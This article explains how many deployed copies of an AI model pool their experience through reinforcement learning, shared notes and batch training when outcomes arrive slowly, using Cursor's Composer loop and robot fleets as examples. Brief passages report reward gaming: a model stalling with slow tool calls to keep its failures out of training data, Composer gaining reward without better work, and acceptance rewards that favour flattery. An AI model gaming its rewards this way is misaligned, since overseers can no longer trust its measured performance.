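# Pooling experience across many AI copies when feedback is slow

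## How deployed AI copies can learn from one another

*Continual learning* is learning that continues after a model has entered use. In one form of it, many copies of the same model work at the same time, and what one copy learns reaches the rest. A *copy* is one running instance of a model. All copies of a given version start out identical because they run on the same *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to its input. One copy may be repairing a bank's software while another answers a shop's customers.

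A model's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its actions. In a language model, the weights determine the policy by giving a probability to every possible next piece of text, and so to every reply, command or edit. A *trial* is one attempt at a task by one copy, from the first action to the *outcome*. The outcome is the result used to judge the attempt, such as whether a programmer keeps an edit or a customer buys something. *Pooling* means using the trials of many copies to update one shared policy.

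### The learning loop

Copies can share experience through repeated updates to their weights. The operator records each copy's trials and their outcomes, and a training program uses the pooled trials to adjust the weights, producing a new version of the policy. The operator tests that version and, if it passes, sends it to all the copies. The operator then records their new trials for the next update.

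*Learning on the job* (Feng, 2026), a talk for engineers, starts with the simplest case, a model that practises on mathematics questions with known answers. A central program sends the model a question and collects its answer. A grader scores the answer, and a training engine uses a batch of scored answers to work out how to change the weights. The last step copies the changed weights to the machines that run the model. Without it, the copies would keep using the old weights, and the next batch could not build on this one. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a loop with the same structure, which the software company Cursor runs on its customers' coding sessions.

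Leaving out trials that lack an outcome can distort what a model learns from the rest. In one training run that Feng describes, engineers discarded every trial that ran past a time limit instead of scoring it as a failure. A model stuck on a hard problem could then make slow tool calls until its time ran out and so keep the failure out of the training data.

Testing an update before release matters because the update can remove abilities as well as add them. Neural networks are prone to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what the model learned earlier, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* cites some evidence that larger language models may forget more. Testing also matters for safety because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains, an evaluation holds for the version evaluators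 examined, and a model that keeps learning moves away from that version.

### Reinforcement learning and stale data

The usual way to turn outcomes into new weights is *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, the result receives a reward, and training makes actions that preceded high rewards more likely and actions that preceded low rewards less likely. Nobody has to show the model what it should have done. A popular version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task. Suppose sixteen copies attempt a task, and four succeed and earn a reward of 1 while twelve fail and earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. In the simplest form of the method, these differences determine the direction and strength of each trial's effect on the weights. A single number provides little information about a trial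 with hundreds of steps, any of which may have decided the result. Reinforcement learning therefore needs many trials, which a large fleet of copies can supply.

Every update also ages the data. Trials that come from the current policy are *on-policy*. *Stale data* are outcomes that an older version of the policy produced, and they show how the older version's choices turned out, which the current version may no longer make. Training programs correct for the mismatch with a ratio:

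ρ = π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

Here x is the situation, y is the action the copy took, and π is the probability each version of the policy gives that action. If the old version chose y with probability 0.2 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.3, then ρ is 1.5 and the trial counts one and a half times. Ratios far from 1 make training erratic, so the common methods clip them. Once the new policy has raised the probability of an action that turned out well, or lowered that of one that turned out badly, by a set amount, the trial stops affecting the update.

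Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS* (short for "continual learning as a service"), found a limit to what this correction can do in a small prototype. Other software calls the model through the usual interface, and the system behind it stores each conversation with its reward in a buffer. A second process trains on random batches from the buffer while the model keeps working. The training changes only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, which the system loads into the running model.

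In the test, the model being trained (the defender) had to obey a set of complex rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacking model adapted its tactics as the defender improved. The defender went through each of 100 scenarios once. Fallah and colleagues compared keeping trials in the buffer for up to 1, 5, 25 or 50 weight updates. Longer storage helped up to 25 updates because training could reuse each trial more often, but at 50 the training broke down. With a method called self-distillation, training still worked at 50.

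Those figures come from one model with 8 billion weights on one kind of task, and there is no reason to expect the same limit elsewhere. The exact limit is less instructive than its unit, which is model updates rather than time. A trial would become too old to learn from after two years if the model updated once a month, but after about a day if it updated every hour. The experiment did not test slow outcomes, because an automatic checker scored each conversation as part of the loop.

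### Weights, notes and context

Copies can also share experience without changing their weights. The benchmark *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines learning in an *agent* (a language model that acts on its own through software tools) as updating its weights, a lasting state kept outside them, or both. In practice, the outside state is text, either a set of written notes or a long record of past work.

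The *context* is the text a model has in view while it works: its instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and perhaps the full record of earlier attempts. Learning from context is fast, because a correction in one message can change the next reply without any training. But the lesson stays with the copy that received it unless someone passes the text on, and keeping text in context takes a lot of memory. According to Dwarkesh Patel in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the open model Llama 3 70B keeps 320 kilobytes in working memory for each token (a word or part of a word) in its context. Its weights hold about 0.075 bits per token of training text, which is 35 million times less.

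Copies can also pass on text as notes, which takes fewer resources. A copy that finishes a task writes down what a newcomer would need to know, and later copies read the note into their own context. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that good notes and long contexts could replace weight updates for most practical purposes. It assumes a context of a million tokens, half of which the current task needs. Ten tasks a day, each leaving a thousand tokens of notes, would fill the other half in 50 days, by which time a newer model might be ready to compress the notes. The essay acknowledges that notes supply information and that gains in general ability would still have to wait for the next model. Patel thinks this limitation is too great. He compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone through a line of beginners, each trying the instrument for the first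 time with only the previous beginner's remarks as guidance.

Experiments so far partly support each side. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) let agents write shared notes while handling simulated bank customers. Notes based only on whether the agent was right or wrong raised Mistral Large's success rate to 1.6 times its rate without notes, and notes based on the correct solution raised it to 2.6 times. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem work for the company that makes the note system. A bigger reservation is that each agent attempted the same 97 tasks four times, so some of the gain must come from notes about the same task, which an agent with new customers would not have.

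Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* by scoring each task before the agent could learn from it. Placing records of earlier attempts in the context raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding weight updates by GRPO raised it only slightly further, to 51.6%. Fallah and colleagues got nearly the opposite result on their rule-keeping task. The unaided model kept to the rules 27.2% of the time. With examples in context the rate was 24.1%, and with weight updates by self-distillation it was 75.2%.

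The most likely explanation is that the agents in the two studies had different kinds of things to learn. Those in the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues worked on a series of tasks in one code project or one database, where facts found once stay useful and are easy to pass on as text. Holding out against an opponent who keeps changing tactics is closer to a skill. Even in the first study, agents with records in context often failed to check the task in front of them, and weight updates helped restore the habit of checking. This explanation is only an interpretation of two results, both from small models.

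Products in 2026 mostly share experience through notes. GitHub's Copilot agents can store facts about a project, along with pointers to the lines of code that support them (GitHub, 2026). Another agent on the same project later reads a fact and checks those lines before using it. In GitHub's own comparison, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes with these notes and 83% without them. The feature has been on by default for individual Pro and Pro+ subscribers since March, though they can opt out (GitHub, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents can also share one set of files (Anthropic, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*). In May, Anthropic added a research preview of "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions for recurring mistakes and rewrites the shared notes (Anthropic, *New in Claude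 Managed Agents*, 2026).

Most deployed models still do not update their weights from each user's session. Tablan and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the weights behind agents are fixed at deployment and rarely, if ever, change afterwards. They sell an alternative, so they may have an interest in saying this, but Transformer likewise reports that praising a chat assistant does not change its weights, and that its apparent memory is separately stored text that the model can access.

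Like Cursor, the start-up Trajectory is an exception. It retrains its clients' open models on data from their own use, Inc. Russia reports. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 start-ups built around some way of learning from use, though many of them update notes or instructions rather than weights. On 27 October 2026, two Google researchers presented a method that moves what a model has learned during use into its weights in scheduled offline phases. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats it as research that Google may or may not ship. Patel thinks that by the end of 2027, merged experience from all users could be the main way that models improve.

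### Saved tasks and situations that occur once

Before release, a model practises mostly on tasks that its developers can save and restart. In Patel's example, a thousand copies of a model each receive a duplicate of the same software project and try to build a missing feature. Since every copy starts from the same point, differences in the results come from what the copies did or from chance, and GRPO can compare the attempts directly.

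Deployment rarely reveals how a different action would have turned out in the same situation. Feng points out that the record of a customer conversation contains the agent's reply and the customer's reaction to it. Nobody can find out how the same customer would have reacted to a different reply. A friendly customer may accept a poor answer and an angry one may reject a good answer, so each outcome reflects both the quality of the action and the luck of the situation.

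A model can still learn from situations that occur only once. Fallah and colleagues had to give up GRPO, which needs several attempts at the same task, and turned to methods that need only one. One of these trains a second network to predict the reward, then compares the trial's actual reward with the prediction. The most successful method, self-distillation, adds the feedback on a finished trial to the model's context and trains the model toward the choices it would have made with that feedback. Feng is more cautious about self-distillation because he thinks it has so far taught models only narrow new behaviours.

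Tasks that can't be replayed differ in how soon their outcomes arrive. A customer conversation happens once, but the customer reacts within minutes, so a fleet of AI copies that holds a million conversations a day can learn from them the same evening. Patel's harder cases are building a business, winning a lawsuit and getting a candidate elected. These can't be replayed either, and their results may take months or years.

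Suppose ten thousand copies of one model each begin a six-month project today. In six months they will return ten thousand outcomes, with none arriving earlier. A single copy doing one project at a time would need five thousand years to collect as many, but it could change its approach after each project. The ten thousand copies will all have finished their work before the first outcome is in. How much of what the single copy would learn can they learn in six months?

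## Throughput, latency and the trials in between

*Throughput* is the number of outcomes the whole fleet receives per day. *Latency* is the time from an action to the outcome used to judge it. With the six-month projects, the ten thousand copies average about 55 outcomes a day, and the single copy gets two a year. Latency is six months for both, and doubling the fleet would double its throughput without changing its latency.

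In a trial with many actions, the delay between action and outcome is longest for the earliest actions. The examples below measure latency from the start of the trial.

### Little's law

A trial is *in flight* from the moment a copy begins it until its outcome arrives. The number of trials in flight follows from a theorem about queues that the operations researcher John Little published in 1961. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gives it as:

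L = λW

L is the average number of items in a system, λ is the average rate at which they arrive, and W is the average time each one spends there. For a fleet of AI copies, this becomes:

trials in flight = trials started per day × latency in days

One of Little's examples is a supermarket that starts and ends the day empty. Suppose it opens for 10 hours and 200 customers spend half an hour each inside, which makes 100 customer-hours. Dividing by the 10 opening hours gives an average of 10 customers in the shop. Multiplying the arrival rate of 20 an hour by the half-hour visit also gives 10. The two calculations agree because they use the same 100 customer-hours, and each customer adds to that total for as long as they are in the shop to be counted. If A is the total time customers spend inside, T the length of the day and N the number of customers, then the average number in the shop is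 L = A/T, the arrival rate is λ = N/T and the average visit is W = A/N, so L = λW.

The proof does not require customers to arrive at a steady rate or leave in any particular order, and it does not depend on what they are waiting for. The law therefore applies equally to trials waiting for a customer's click or a court's verdict.

If 10,000 copies each start five trials a day, they start 50,000 a day in total. When outcomes take an hour, about 2,100 trials are awaiting results at any time. When outcomes take 30 days, that number is 1.5 million, and when they take a year, it is about 18 million. Throughput eventually settles at 50,000 outcomes a day in all three cases. But with year-long outcomes, the copies start about 18 million trials before the first result arrives, and they choose every action in those trials without knowing how any of the others will turn out.

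An operator could easily underestimate the delay during that first year. The number of trials in flight climbs steadily from zero to 18 million, so it averages about 9 million over the year. Little's law still holds exactly, but W now includes only the waiting that has happened so far, which averages half a year, or half the true latency. Little warns of this problem when items remain in the system after the observation period ends.

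Average latency can also hide a mix of fast and slow outcomes. As Little shows, the law holds separately for each class of items. If 45,000 of the daily trials have outcomes within an hour and 5,000 take 30 days, about 1,900 fast trials and 150,000 slow ones are in flight. The average latency is about three days, which is typical of neither group. Slow trials make up 10% of the trials started each day but almost 99% of those in flight.

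These examples assume that a copy can start other work while it waits. That is reasonable for a sales agent, which can write to the next customer while the last one decides, but not for a copy that works on one project for six months. If each copy is busy with one trial until the outcome arrives, a fleet of 10,000 can have at most 10,000 trials in progress, and its daily throughput is 10,000 divided by the latency in days. Longer tasks then reduce the number of outcomes per day as well as delaying them.

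Adding copies can increase latency if something else limits how fast outcomes arrive. Little describes a load test of a computer server in which response time rose steeply as requests increased, until the server was effectively dropping any beyond about 18 a second. He thinks the queue used up memory and slowed the work. Human reviewers could become a similar bottleneck for AI copies. If reviewers can judge 40,000 trials a day and the copies complete 50,000, the backlog after 30 days is 300,000, and a trial that joins it then waits seven and a half days for review.

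### The parts of a round

A *round* is one full pass of acting, waiting for outcomes, updating the policy and redeploying it. The copies choose every trial in a round without knowing the outcomes of the others, and they can act on what they have learned only when the next round starts. After the copies act, the rest of the round is spent waiting, training, testing and redeploying, and adding copies affects each of these steps differently.

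More copies shorten the wait only by starting the trials sooner. Suppose an update needs 50,000 trials. A fleet of 10,000 copies takes a day to start them, and a fleet of 100,000 takes 2.4 hours. If outcomes take an hour, the larger fleet has all its data after 3.4 hours instead of 25. If outcomes take 30 days, it has all its data after 30.1 days instead of 31.

Training time depends mainly on the available processors and how well engineers use them. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks describe a training run in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. The model practised on simulated coding tasks, so training didn't have to wait for customers. Each training step took 5 to 15 minutes. To speed up the run, Cursor also borrowed processors that served the previous version of Composer, at hours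 when few customers were using it. If processors are scarce, running more copies for customers could therefore leave fewer processors for training.

Redeploying takes more work with more copies, because the new weights have to reach more machines. Composer's weights took up a terabyte, and the machines that ran the practice sessions were in clusters around the world. Because a training step changes only some of the weights, the engineers sent compressed changes, which could be about 20 times smaller than the full model and could be sent within minutes.

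Many copies can work through a stored set of test problems at once, so a larger fleet finishes such a test sooner. Tests on real customers are slower because their outcomes also take time to arrive. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source loop that trains a code-completion model on whether users accept its suggestions. The loop ends with an *A/B test*, in which some users get the old version and others get the new one. The operator deploys the new version if users accept more of its suggestions. This test is quick when users respond at once. If the relevant outcome took 30 days, the test would add another 30 days to each round, leaving six rounds a year instead of twelve. The operator could recover some of that time by using the test's outcomes as training data for the next round.

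The table leaves out such customer tests. It assumes that all trials in a round start together and that training, testing and redeploying take five hours after the outcomes arrive. The number of trials in flight is for the fleet that starts 50,000 a day.

| Latency | Trials in flight | Length of a round | Complete rounds in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | about 2,100 | 6 hours | 1,460 |
| 1 day | 50,000 | 29 hours | 302 |
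| 30 days | 1.5 million | 30 days and 5 hours | 12 |
| 1 year | about 18 million | 1 year and 5 hours | 0 |

Faster processing helps only when outcomes arrive quickly. If processing took no time instead of five hours, the fleet with one-hour outcomes would complete 8,760 rounds a year, six times as many as before, but the fleet with 30-day outcomes would still complete 12. More copies would add trials to each of those 12 rounds without adding rounds.

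### Update interval and response time

An operator can prepare the next update before finishing the current round. The *update interval* is the time between successive versions of the shared policy. The *response time* is the time from deploying a change to learning from outcomes whether it helped. The update interval can be much shorter than the response time because outcomes from older trials keep arriving.

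In Cursor's simulated training, the copies already practised while the model trained. The simplest arrangement alternates practice and training, which Dzhulgakov says leaves half the processors idle. Cursor and Fireworks instead ran both at once, starting new practice sessions with the latest weights and feeding results into training as they came in. Some results therefore came from weights that were out of date by the time a session ended. Dzhulgakov thinks this might reduce training quality by a few percent, but that the better use of the processors more than makes up for it. Sessions took 5 to 10 minutes and training steps about as long, so the results usually came from weights only a version or two old.

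The same arrangement works with slow outcomes, but the data are much older. Once a fleet with a 30-day latency has been running for a month, it receives 50,000 outcomes a day, or about 10,400 every five hours. The operator can train a new version on each batch and release it, making 144 versions in 30 days, all trained on the results of month-old actions.

Suppose the copies sell monthly subscriptions, and on 1 March a new version begins to offer larger discounts. The operator wants to know whether the customers who accept will renew, and the first renewals are due on 31 March. Every update before then uses the outcomes of offers from late January and February, which can't show whether the March discounts worked. By the time the first evidence arrives, the fleet has started 1.5 million more trials, and the operator needs a record of which version made each offer to know which version each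 outcome reflects.

Frequent updates could make a mistake worse before new outcomes arrive. If the February outcomes favoured larger discounts, each update in March might raise the discount again before anyone had seen the effect of the first increase. Jackson and colleagues give a similar reason for keeping Composer's data fresh. Training on trials from older versions makes it more likely that updates will push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The probability ratio and clipping described earlier limit this risk, but they don't replace the missing March outcomes.

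The age of the data also matters. In the prototype by Fallah and colleagues, one training method broke down when the buffer kept trials for 50 updates, or about ten days at one update every five hours. At that rate, an outcome that takes 30 days to observe would arrive 144 updates late. Updating once a day would reduce the delay to 30 updates, but the operator would still wait 30 days to learn whether a change had helped.

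Many current systems also have a long update interval. In AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), Ronak Malde, the founder of Trajectory, calls the present stage "pseudo-continual learning". Customers generate data all the time, but engineers still train models in separate batches and upload the new model after each one. The data may be stale by the time it is used for training. Malde says a complete solution is still far away. Better engineering could remove this training delay, since it comes from processing outcomes that have already arrived.

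### Cursor's production loop

Cursor has one of the best-documented feedback loops in commercial use, and it benefits from outcomes that arrive very quickly. The company first built it for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. The model had to learn when to suggest nothing as well as what to suggest, because a wrong suggestion distracts the programmer.

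Jain explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will make only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The real reward also accounted for the suggestion's size and other details.

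Cursor had to release each new version to users to get fresh data for the next update. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab received 25 to 33 million requests in that time at its average rate. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes for the same amount of use, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

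On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel points out that all those requests trained the model on the same objective, predicting which edits users would accept. This made Tab an unusually good case for pooling. Feedback also arrived almost immediately, so Cursor could spread an enormous number of requests over many successive rounds of training each day.

Composer can read files, run commands and edit code over a whole session, so its users take longer to judge the result. Jackson and colleagues reported in March 2026 that Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Each training cycle collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through its test suites, including its own benchmark of real software work, and releases it if the results show no significant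 decline.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, and Cursor can release a new version several times a day. The five hours seem to include data collection, so Composer's rounds could be slightly shorter than the six hours in the table. Because feedback arrives well within a cycle, nearly all the training data are on-policy. The rewards are still noisy, and Jackson and colleagues say each update needs a large batch to make progress. They also had to correct cases in which Composer gained reward without doing better work.

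In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of its edits that stayed in the users' code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response latency, the time users wait for the model, fell by 10.3%. These are Cursor's own figures. Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users, the length of the test, the margins of error or how long an edit had to survive to count as kept. The results are evidence that the loop improved a product in regular use, but they can't show how much better the software was a year later.

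The loop is also only one part of Composer's training. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model was first trained further on text and code, then trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate real use. Most of that work happens before customers see the model, so the A/B figures measure a gain on top of abilities that Composer already had.

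No later measurements of the production loop appear to be public, although the company and its models have since changed. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November. The developers' more recent accounts of training emphasise long tasks. For example, Cursor trained its later model Grok 4.7 with a longer run of reinforcement learning that favoured problems lasting many hours.

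Jackson and colleagues had expected this shift, with agents increasingly working in the background and returning to the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a complete piece of work instead of a single edit. The agents would also complete fewer tasks. If 10,000 copies work around the clock on one-hour tasks, they finish 240,000 a day. On eight-hour tasks they finish 30,000, and the model has to learn about a much longer series of actions from each outcome.

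Cursor describes one response to that problem in its account of Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. In a session with hundreds of tool calls, a single failed call has little effect on the final reward. Cursor therefore applies self-distillation at the point of the mistake, using a hint such as a list of the available tools. This gets more information from a long session, but it works best for mistakes that are visible immediately. A poor software design choice may not cause an error message until months later.

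Cursor's products are now moving toward work on that timescale. *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta* describes a workspace, introduced in October 2026, in which a coordinating agent keeps track of a project over months and delegates tasks to thousands of other agents. Users will probably comment along the way, giving the model some early feedback. But if a customer judged only the finished work after three months, a loop that released a model version every five hours would have gone through more than 400 versions by then.

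## What more copies add to each round

More copies run more trials in each round. The extra outcomes reduce noise, so the operator can tell a real improvement from luck, and they cover more of the situations that the copies will meet. Each extra copy adds less to both benefits than the one before, which fits Patel's guess, but the additions shrink at very different speeds for the two benefits.

### Less noise

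Suppose a sales agent succeeds in half of its trials. In a run of 100 trials it might close 45 sales or 56 by chance alone. The usual measure of this variation is the *standard error* of the success rate:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the true success rate and n is the number of trials. A single success-or-failure outcome has variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent trials add, so the number of successes in n trials has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the number of successes by n gives the observed success rate and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this variance, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many trials. When p is 0.5, the standard error is 5 percentage points after 100 trials, 0.5 points after 10,000 and 0.05 points after a million.

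Now suppose the operator wants to know whether a new sales pitch raises the success rate from 50% to 51%. In a fleet that starts 50,000 trials a day, that one point is worth 500 extra sales a day. The number of trials needed for each pitch is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5% (95% confidence). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the one-point gain if it is real (80% power). The result is about 39,000 trials per pitch, or 78,500 in all.

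One copy that starts five trials a day would need 43 years to start all the trials. A fleet of 10,000 copies can start them in 1.6 days, so if outcomes take 30 days, the operator has an answer after 31.6 days. With 100,000 copies, the answer comes after 30.2 days, which is 1.4 days sooner.

The result changes with the size of the difference. The times below include the 30-day wait.

| Success rates to tell apart | Trials for both options | One copy | 10,000 copies | 100,000 copies |
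|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | about 770 | 6 months | 30.0 days | 30.0 days |
| 50% and 55% | about 3,100 | 1.8 years | 30.1 days | 30.0 days |
| 50% and 51% | about 78,500 | 43 years | 31.6 days | 30.2 days |
| 50% and 50.1% | about 7.8 million | 4,300 years | 187 days | 46 days |

Extra copies save a lot of time only while starting the trials takes longer than waiting for the outcomes. In the one-point test, about 520 copies would make the two stages equally long, at 30 days each, and cut the total time from 43 years to 60 days. Adding more copies could at most halve that, because the 30-day wait for outcomes would remain.

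These calculations assume that the trials are independent, but trials in the same week often aren't, because a holiday or bad news can affect thousands of customers at once. If any two outcomes have correlation r, n trials estimate a success rate only as precisely as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent trials would. With a correlation of just 0.001, 50,000 trials are equivalent to about 980 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than 1,000.

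Running both pitches in the same week removes much of this problem, because a bad week lowers both success rates. But it does not help if the week affects the pitches differently. A discount might win customers in December and make no difference in March, and running more copies in December could not reveal that change.

More trials also can't correct an outcome that measures the wrong thing. If customers accept flattering answers more readily than correct ones, more copies will measure the acceptance rate more precisely, and the next update will push the policy more reliably toward flattery.

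### Wider coverage

A fleet regularly meets situations that a single copy would probably never see. Suppose one bank customer in 100,000 reports a particular kind of fraud. A copy that deals with five customers a day would get such a report once in 55 years on average, while a fleet that deals with 50,000 a day would get one every two days. If a situation occurs in a share q of all trials, the chance of meeting it at least once in n trials is:

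1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A 95% chance takes about 3/q trials. For the fraud report, that is 300,000 trials, or six days for the fleet.

One case is rarely enough to learn from. If the model needs 100 cases to learn how to handle the fraud, 10,000 copies will take 200 days to encounter them and 100,000 copies will take 20. Outcomes arrive 30 days later, so the smaller fleet has its data after 230 days and the larger one after 50. The extra 90,000 copies saved 1.4 days in the sales test, but they save 180 days here because 10,000 copies encounter this fraud only about once every two days.

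The same reasoning applies to small groups of customers. If the operator wants to test the new sales pitch on a group that makes up 1% of customers, 10,000 copies would take 157 days to start enough trials, and 100,000 copies would take 16 days. A fleet can have far more data than it needs about common cases but too little about unusual ones.

Copies widen coverage only if they work under different conditions. A thousand copies that practise on duplicates of one software project learn a lot about that project but little about others. Copies that work for an operator's customers encounter more variety, but only as much as exists among those customers.

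The shared policy is another limit, since copies running on the same weights tend to handle the same situation in the same way. If the policy gives an unusual sales pitch a one-in-a-million chance, a fleet with 50,000 trials a day will try it about once every 20 days, however good it might be. To test it more often, the operator would have to tell some copies to use it.

### When a larger batch stops improving an update

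Noise affects weight updates much as it affects a comparison of two sales pitches. The training program calculates a small change to every weight from each trial, then averages these changes over a *batch*, the set of trials used for one update. The average is an estimate of the *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the expected reward fastest.

A larger batch gives a better estimate of the gradient, the direction in which small changes improve the policy fastest. After a large enough change, the best direction is different, and finding it takes trials with the new policy. So even an operator with unlimited trials would need a minimum number of updates.

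McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described this limit with a formula that Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, restate as:

K = K_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

K is the number of updates needed to reach a chosen level of performance, K_min is the minimum with unlimited data, and B is the number of trials in a batch. B_crit is the *critical batch size*, at which training takes twice the minimum number of updates. Doubling the batch nearly halves the number of updates when B is well below B_crit, but when B is well above it, doubling barely reduces the updates and nearly doubles the total number of trials. Going from the critical size to ten times that size cuts the updates by 45% and multiplies the total number of trials by five and a half.

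McCandlish and colleagues could predict the critical size to within an order of magnitude by measuring how much the gradient varied from example to example. The critical size ranged from 20, for a network that compressed and rebuilt pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million, and it could change during a training run.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule from earlier measurements by Zhang and colleagues. For language models that learn from stored text, the critical batch size grows with the total amount of training text to the power of 0.47. Ten times as much text allows batches about three times as large, so a model that trains at the critical size still needs 3.4 times as many updates. The extra updates take processor time but no waiting, because all the text is available from the start.

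Li and colleagues tested the limit in reinforcement learning. They trained a language model with GRPO on mathematics problems until it scored at least about 77% on two years of a competition exam. They varied the number of answers per update and increased the step size with the square root of the batch size.

| Answers per update | Updates needed | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 200 | 102,000 |
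| 1,024 | 120 | 123,000 |
| 2,048 | 60 | 123,000 |
| 4,096 | 30 | 123,000 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 123,000 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 197,000 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 197,000 |

Li and colleagues tested the model only at intervals, so the counts are approximate. Up to 8,192 answers per update, larger batches reduced the number of updates and left the total data about the same. Beyond that, the model needed 60% more data. Training took 8.4 hours with 8,192 answers and 14 hours with 32,768, because the processors had to produce the extra answers.

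If each update had to wait 30 days for its outcomes, 200 updates would take more than 16 years, 15 would take 15 months and six would take six months. The largest batch, which was wasteful in the experiment, would then be the fastest choice. When latency is long, a large fleet can shorten learning mainly by getting more from each round, so that it needs fewer. This works until the number of rounds approaches the problem's *serial depth*, the smallest number it needs however many trials each round holds.

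The operator gets this benefit only by taking larger steps. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 answers without changing the step size, the model needed 100 updates instead of 60. An operator could also divide one round's outcomes among several smaller steps, but each step would make the remaining data staler.

Longer tasks can make use of larger batches. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measured this in two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged figure run. The policy received a single reward at the end of each trial, and the trials lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions. To find the true gradient as nearly as possible, they averaged about two million trials. They then checked how closely the estimates from smaller batches agreed with it, using the formula:

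agreement ≈ c/√(1 + ν/B)

An agreement of 1 means the two directions are identical, and 0 means the estimate gives no information about the true direction. The constant c is the agreement an unlimited batch would reach, which is below 1 if the method has a systematic error. The *noise scale* ν measures how much trials vary relative to the strength of the average gradient.

For the running figure, the noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200. For the pendulum, it rose from 13 to 533. This is probably because each reward covered more actions. If c is 1, a batch of 4,000 trials gives an agreement of 0.98 in the running figure's short task but only 0.71 in the long one. In the long task, increasing the batch to 40,000 trials is well worthwhile because it raises the agreement to 0.95, but a further increase to 400,000 adds very little, raising it to 0.995.

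Wei and colleagues did not measure the noise scale in language models, so nobody can use these figures to choose the best batch for a six-month project. Their experiments with language models suggest that better use of each trial can replace some of the extra trials. One method used a *critic*, a second network trained to predict the reward partway through a task. On software tasks in a command-line terminal, 128 trials per update with a critic worked about as well as 512 with GRPO, which has no critic, and took 91 hours of processor time instead of 342. At 2,048 trials per update, the critic no longer had an advantage. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

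### Experiments with robot fleets

Robots are a good test of pooling because each can make only one attempt at a time, in real time. Two studies in 2026 varied how many robots shared a policy. The robot maker AgiBot took part in both and supplied the robots.

Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SOP*, had two-armed robots restock grocery shelves. A person took control when a robot was about to fail. The training program taught the policy to imitate these corrections and published new weights every 25 training steps. The robots switched to the new weights between trials. Starting from the same trained policy, one robot took 173.6 minutes to reach 80% success, two took 126.5 and four took 71.7.

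Pan and colleagues call this scaling near-linear, which seems generous. Four robots learned 2.4 times as fast as one, about 60% of the fourfold gain that linear scaling would give, and they used 65% more robot time in total. All three fleets had the same amount of processing power for training, which may have held back the larger ones. The exact speed-up is also uncertain, because there is only one reported time per fleet size, with no margin of error.

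The larger fleets also ended with better policies. After three hours, the success rate was 80.5% with one robot, 88.7% with two and 92.5% with four. Pan and colleagues think that data from several robots kept the policy from adapting too closely to the quirks of one workstation. They also found that the kind of data mattered more than the amount. Adding 80 hours of human demonstrations to the training data of a weaker starting policy raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%. Three hours of practice with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80%, presumably because the practice showed where that policy failed.

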